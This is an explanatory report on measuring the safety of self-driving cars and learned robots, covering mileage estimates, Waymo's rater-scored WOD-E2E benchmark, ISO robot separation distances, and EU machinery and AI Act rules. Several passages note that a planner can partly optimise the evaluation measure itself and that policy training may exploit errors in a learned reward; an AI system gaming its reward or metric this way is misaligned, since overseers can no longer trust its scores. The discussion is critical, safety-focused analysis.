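Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes far more driving than showing that they are no worse. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, there would be about 50 deaths with human drivers and about 40 with the better cars, a difference that random variation can hide. The paper criticizes estimates of this kind from RAND and two automotive suppliers and manufacturers for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when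 crashes are few. That criticism doesn't apply to the figure of 300 million miles, because the zero-failure calculation doesn't use the normal distribution.

Crashes of all kinds are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. In a discussion among safety engineers, one participant concluded from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be needed. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. A million miles on sunny suburban roads would not be enough. Software updates also complicate the measurement, because the miles before an update were driven under a different policy.

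### Asking people to judge rare scenes

Developers can search driving logs for rare situations instead of waiting for them to occur. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) assembled 4,021 short recordings of unusual scenes from the logs of Waymo, a self-driving car company. The scenes include a flock of birds on the road, a falling scooter and cyclists losing control. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, software picked out 6,888 miles as unusual, and people kept about 30% of those, or roughly 2,000 miles (0.03% of the total).

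In part of the collection, a trained rater finds the moment in each scene when the car has to make a decision. A program proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds and narrows them to about a dozen. The rater picks three, at least one of them good, and scores each one. Every path starts at 10 points and loses 2 for a violation involving safety, the law or slow reactions, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when several faults occur together. The three scores also give three preference comparisons, except where paths tie.

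A planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, then earns a Rater Feedback Score according to how close its own path comes to a rated one. At fast speeds, five seconds ahead, it gets full marks if it is within 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthwise. Beyond that,

score = rating × 0.1^(largest error ÷ its limit − 1)

A path 2.7 metres to the side of one rated 10 is off by 1.5 times the limit, so it scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. The program takes the best score over the three rated paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises any final score below 4 to 4.

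### What ratings add to collision measures

A collision measure requires the position and future path of everything on the road, which are hard to label for a flock of birds. It also counts leaving the road as a serious fault, even when a driver swerves onto the verge to avoid someone. The other common measure, the average distance from the recorded car's path, penalises safe alternatives to that path. People can recognise several good responses to the same event, and can also judge whether the car reacted promptly or braked for no reason.

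Among 19 planners that outside teams submitted, average distance and Rater Feedback Score were only mildly related. WayNet was among the best on distance but well below most of the others on Rater Feedback Score. Xu and colleagues therefore conclude that distance alone is not enough to evaluate a planner.

Ratings cannot replace collision measures. Under the standard deductions, two needless bursts of braking lose as many points as one safety violation, and a path with a single near miss can still score 8. The limits on position are also too loose for judging collisions, since there may be a cyclist 1.8 metres to one side. The floor of 4 means that a wrong but harmless turn and a fatal one can get the same score. A sensible evaluation would first reject every path that hits something and then use the ratings to rank the rest.

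Three of the planners make a natural comparison because they all use versions of the same language model, Qwen2.5, to read camera images and write out a path.

| Planner | Reward in the final stage of training | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Rater Feedback Score | 7.986 |
| HMVLM | No reinforcement learning | 7.736 |
| AutoVLA | Distance from the recorded path | 7.556 |

Xu and colleagues attribute much of Poutine's gain from reinforcement learning to its reward, which matches the final measure. But the three planners also differed in their training data and written reasoning, and HMVLM beat AutoVLA without using a reward. Poutine's score also partly reflects how well it optimised the measure itself. An independent test, such as a new panel of raters judging its actual paths, would show whether people prefer its driving.

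In this test, each planner proposed a path from a recording instead of driving a car. The recorded traffic carried on as before, so the scores don't show what happens when a small error puts the car somewhere unfamiliar or another driver reacts to it. Xu and colleagues chose this set-up because simulating the cameras realistically would cost too much. The method allows testing on rare scenes without a billion miles of driving, but it doesn't produce a crash rate.

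### A distance that does not depend on the reward

Engineers can calculate how far a person must be from a factory robot arm for it to stop in time. This method, called speed and separation monitoring, appears in ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices*, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to the machinery-safety company IBF Solutions, the specification's content is now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for installing industrial robots.

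The minimum distance adds up everything that can close the gap before the robot stops:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + allowance for intrusion and sensor error

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed these standards usually assume. The robot is moving at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds to stop, travelling 0.15 metres as it brakes. The last term adds another 0.15 metres, because a hand can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it and because measured positions are never exact.

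| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot before it starts braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot while braking | measured | 0.15 |
| Intrusion and sensor error | allowance | 0.15 |
| Total | | 1.04 |

Most of the distance comes from the person's movement, so a slower sensor adds a lot to it, 0.26 metres for every extra tenth of a second of reaction time. Slowing the robot reduces the distance it travels and also lets it stop sooner, so the person covers less ground in that time. With the same braking force, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second needs 0.64 metres, and one moving at 2 metres per second needs 2.07.

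The safety distance calculation does not use the learned reward. A separate safety controller slows or stops the arm when somebody comes too close, whatever the policy commands. The policy's actions can still make the calculated distance too short. Braking may take longer if the arm is carrying a heavier load or is stretched out, and if it is holding a knife, the distance has to be measured from the tip of the blade. Engineers therefore need to test how quickly the arm stops at the worst speed, load and posture the policy can command, and keep the policy within those limits.

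The distance also assumes that the sensor detects the person. An allowance of 0.15 metres covers a small error in the person's position, but not a neural network's failure to recognise the person at all. Somebody running at 3 metres per second would need 1.60 metres of separation rather than 1.04. A safety filter like the one on the A1 also uses distance, but its user could prefer a setting that lets the robot come closer. User preferences should not be able to reduce the minimum separation.

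Some robots cannot stay at a safe distance from people, because a feeding arm has to reach the person's mouth and an exoskeleton is strapped to the wearer. For robots that touch people, ISO/TS 15066 has a separate method that limits the robot's power and force. These limits don't depend on the reward either, but they permit a gentle movement to the wrong place. ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) excludes settings to which the public or non-working adults have access, so it does not cover a feeding arm in somebody's home.

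### What European law requires of self-changing machines

As of December 2026, a 2006 directive still governs most machinery in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace it on 20 January 2027. The new regulation's rules for machine learning concern systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

Under the new rules, an outside body must assess such a system if it uses machine learning for a safety function, such as detecting people. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards the manufacturer can foresee from how the system's behaviour is meant to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. If software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the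 manufacturer must keep each record for a year.

Another rule forbids the machine and its operator from changing the settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. An owner who tuned a safety filter by comparing walks, as the A1's user did, could break this rule by choosing a setting with too little allowance for slipping. A manufacturer could still offer the tuning if the risk assessment showed that every available setting was safe enough.

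The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a robot that keeps learning from its owner's comparisons. It is less clear whether it covers a policy that a manufacturer trains on comparisons and then freezes before sale. This matters because a frozen policy can be just as wrong as one that keeps learning, although testers can be sure that it will not change.

The Machinery Regulation does not cover cars or most aircraft, which have their own laws, or research machines built for temporary use in laboratories. Most of the robots in the experiments described earlier would probably fall under the last exception.

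### Dates for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 was due to place a second set of duties on AI that performs safety functions in machines. On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the part of the Act whose detailed requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

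| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk uses such as hiring or policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation | by 2 August 2028 |

The requirements to be carried over include risk management, data quality, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Manufacturers will also have to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. Under the AI Act, training data must be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, which is close to a legal requirement for coverage.

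*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, stresses that the Omnibus rearranges these duties without abolishing them. How well that works will depend on the rules the Commission writes. Until it writes them, manufacturers can follow standards made for the AI Act, and the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full from January 2027. But as of August 2026, there were no agreed European standards for AI in machinery.

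Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years, because a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The one-year recording rule should help with such cases from January, at least where the braking system counts as self-evolving.

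### Gaps around learned rewards

Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act sets requirements specific to reward functions. A manufacturer doesn't have to report a reward model's held-out accuracy, show that its comparisons covered dangerous situations, or check whether policy training exploited its errors. The robot standards don't seem to require this either. The Robot Report's list of the main changes to ISO 10218-1 in 2025 includes design, operating modes, functional safety, cybersecurity and collaborative applications, but not learned control.

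Whether the Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment also depends on what a system is for. A network that detects people performs a safety function, but a policy that moves a spoon does not, even though its mistakes can injure somebody. The AI Act's amended definition of a safety component is wider because it includes components whose failure endangers people. But according to the Omnibus, AI used solely for convenience, automation or better performance does not perform a safety function. A manufacturer could describe almost any policy trained on preferences that way, so the Commission will have to settle how to classify such policies in its new requirements.

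Rules could arguably regulate the machine's behaviour and leave the reward alone. If an arm always stops before anyone can touch it, a flawed reward will waste time and materials but should not injure anybody. Requiring a defined movement space could also have prevented the feeding arm's strangest error, since engineers can forbid the space behind the head without knowing the reward. But limiting where the arm can move does not stop it from spilling food or bringing the spoon while the person is still chewing.
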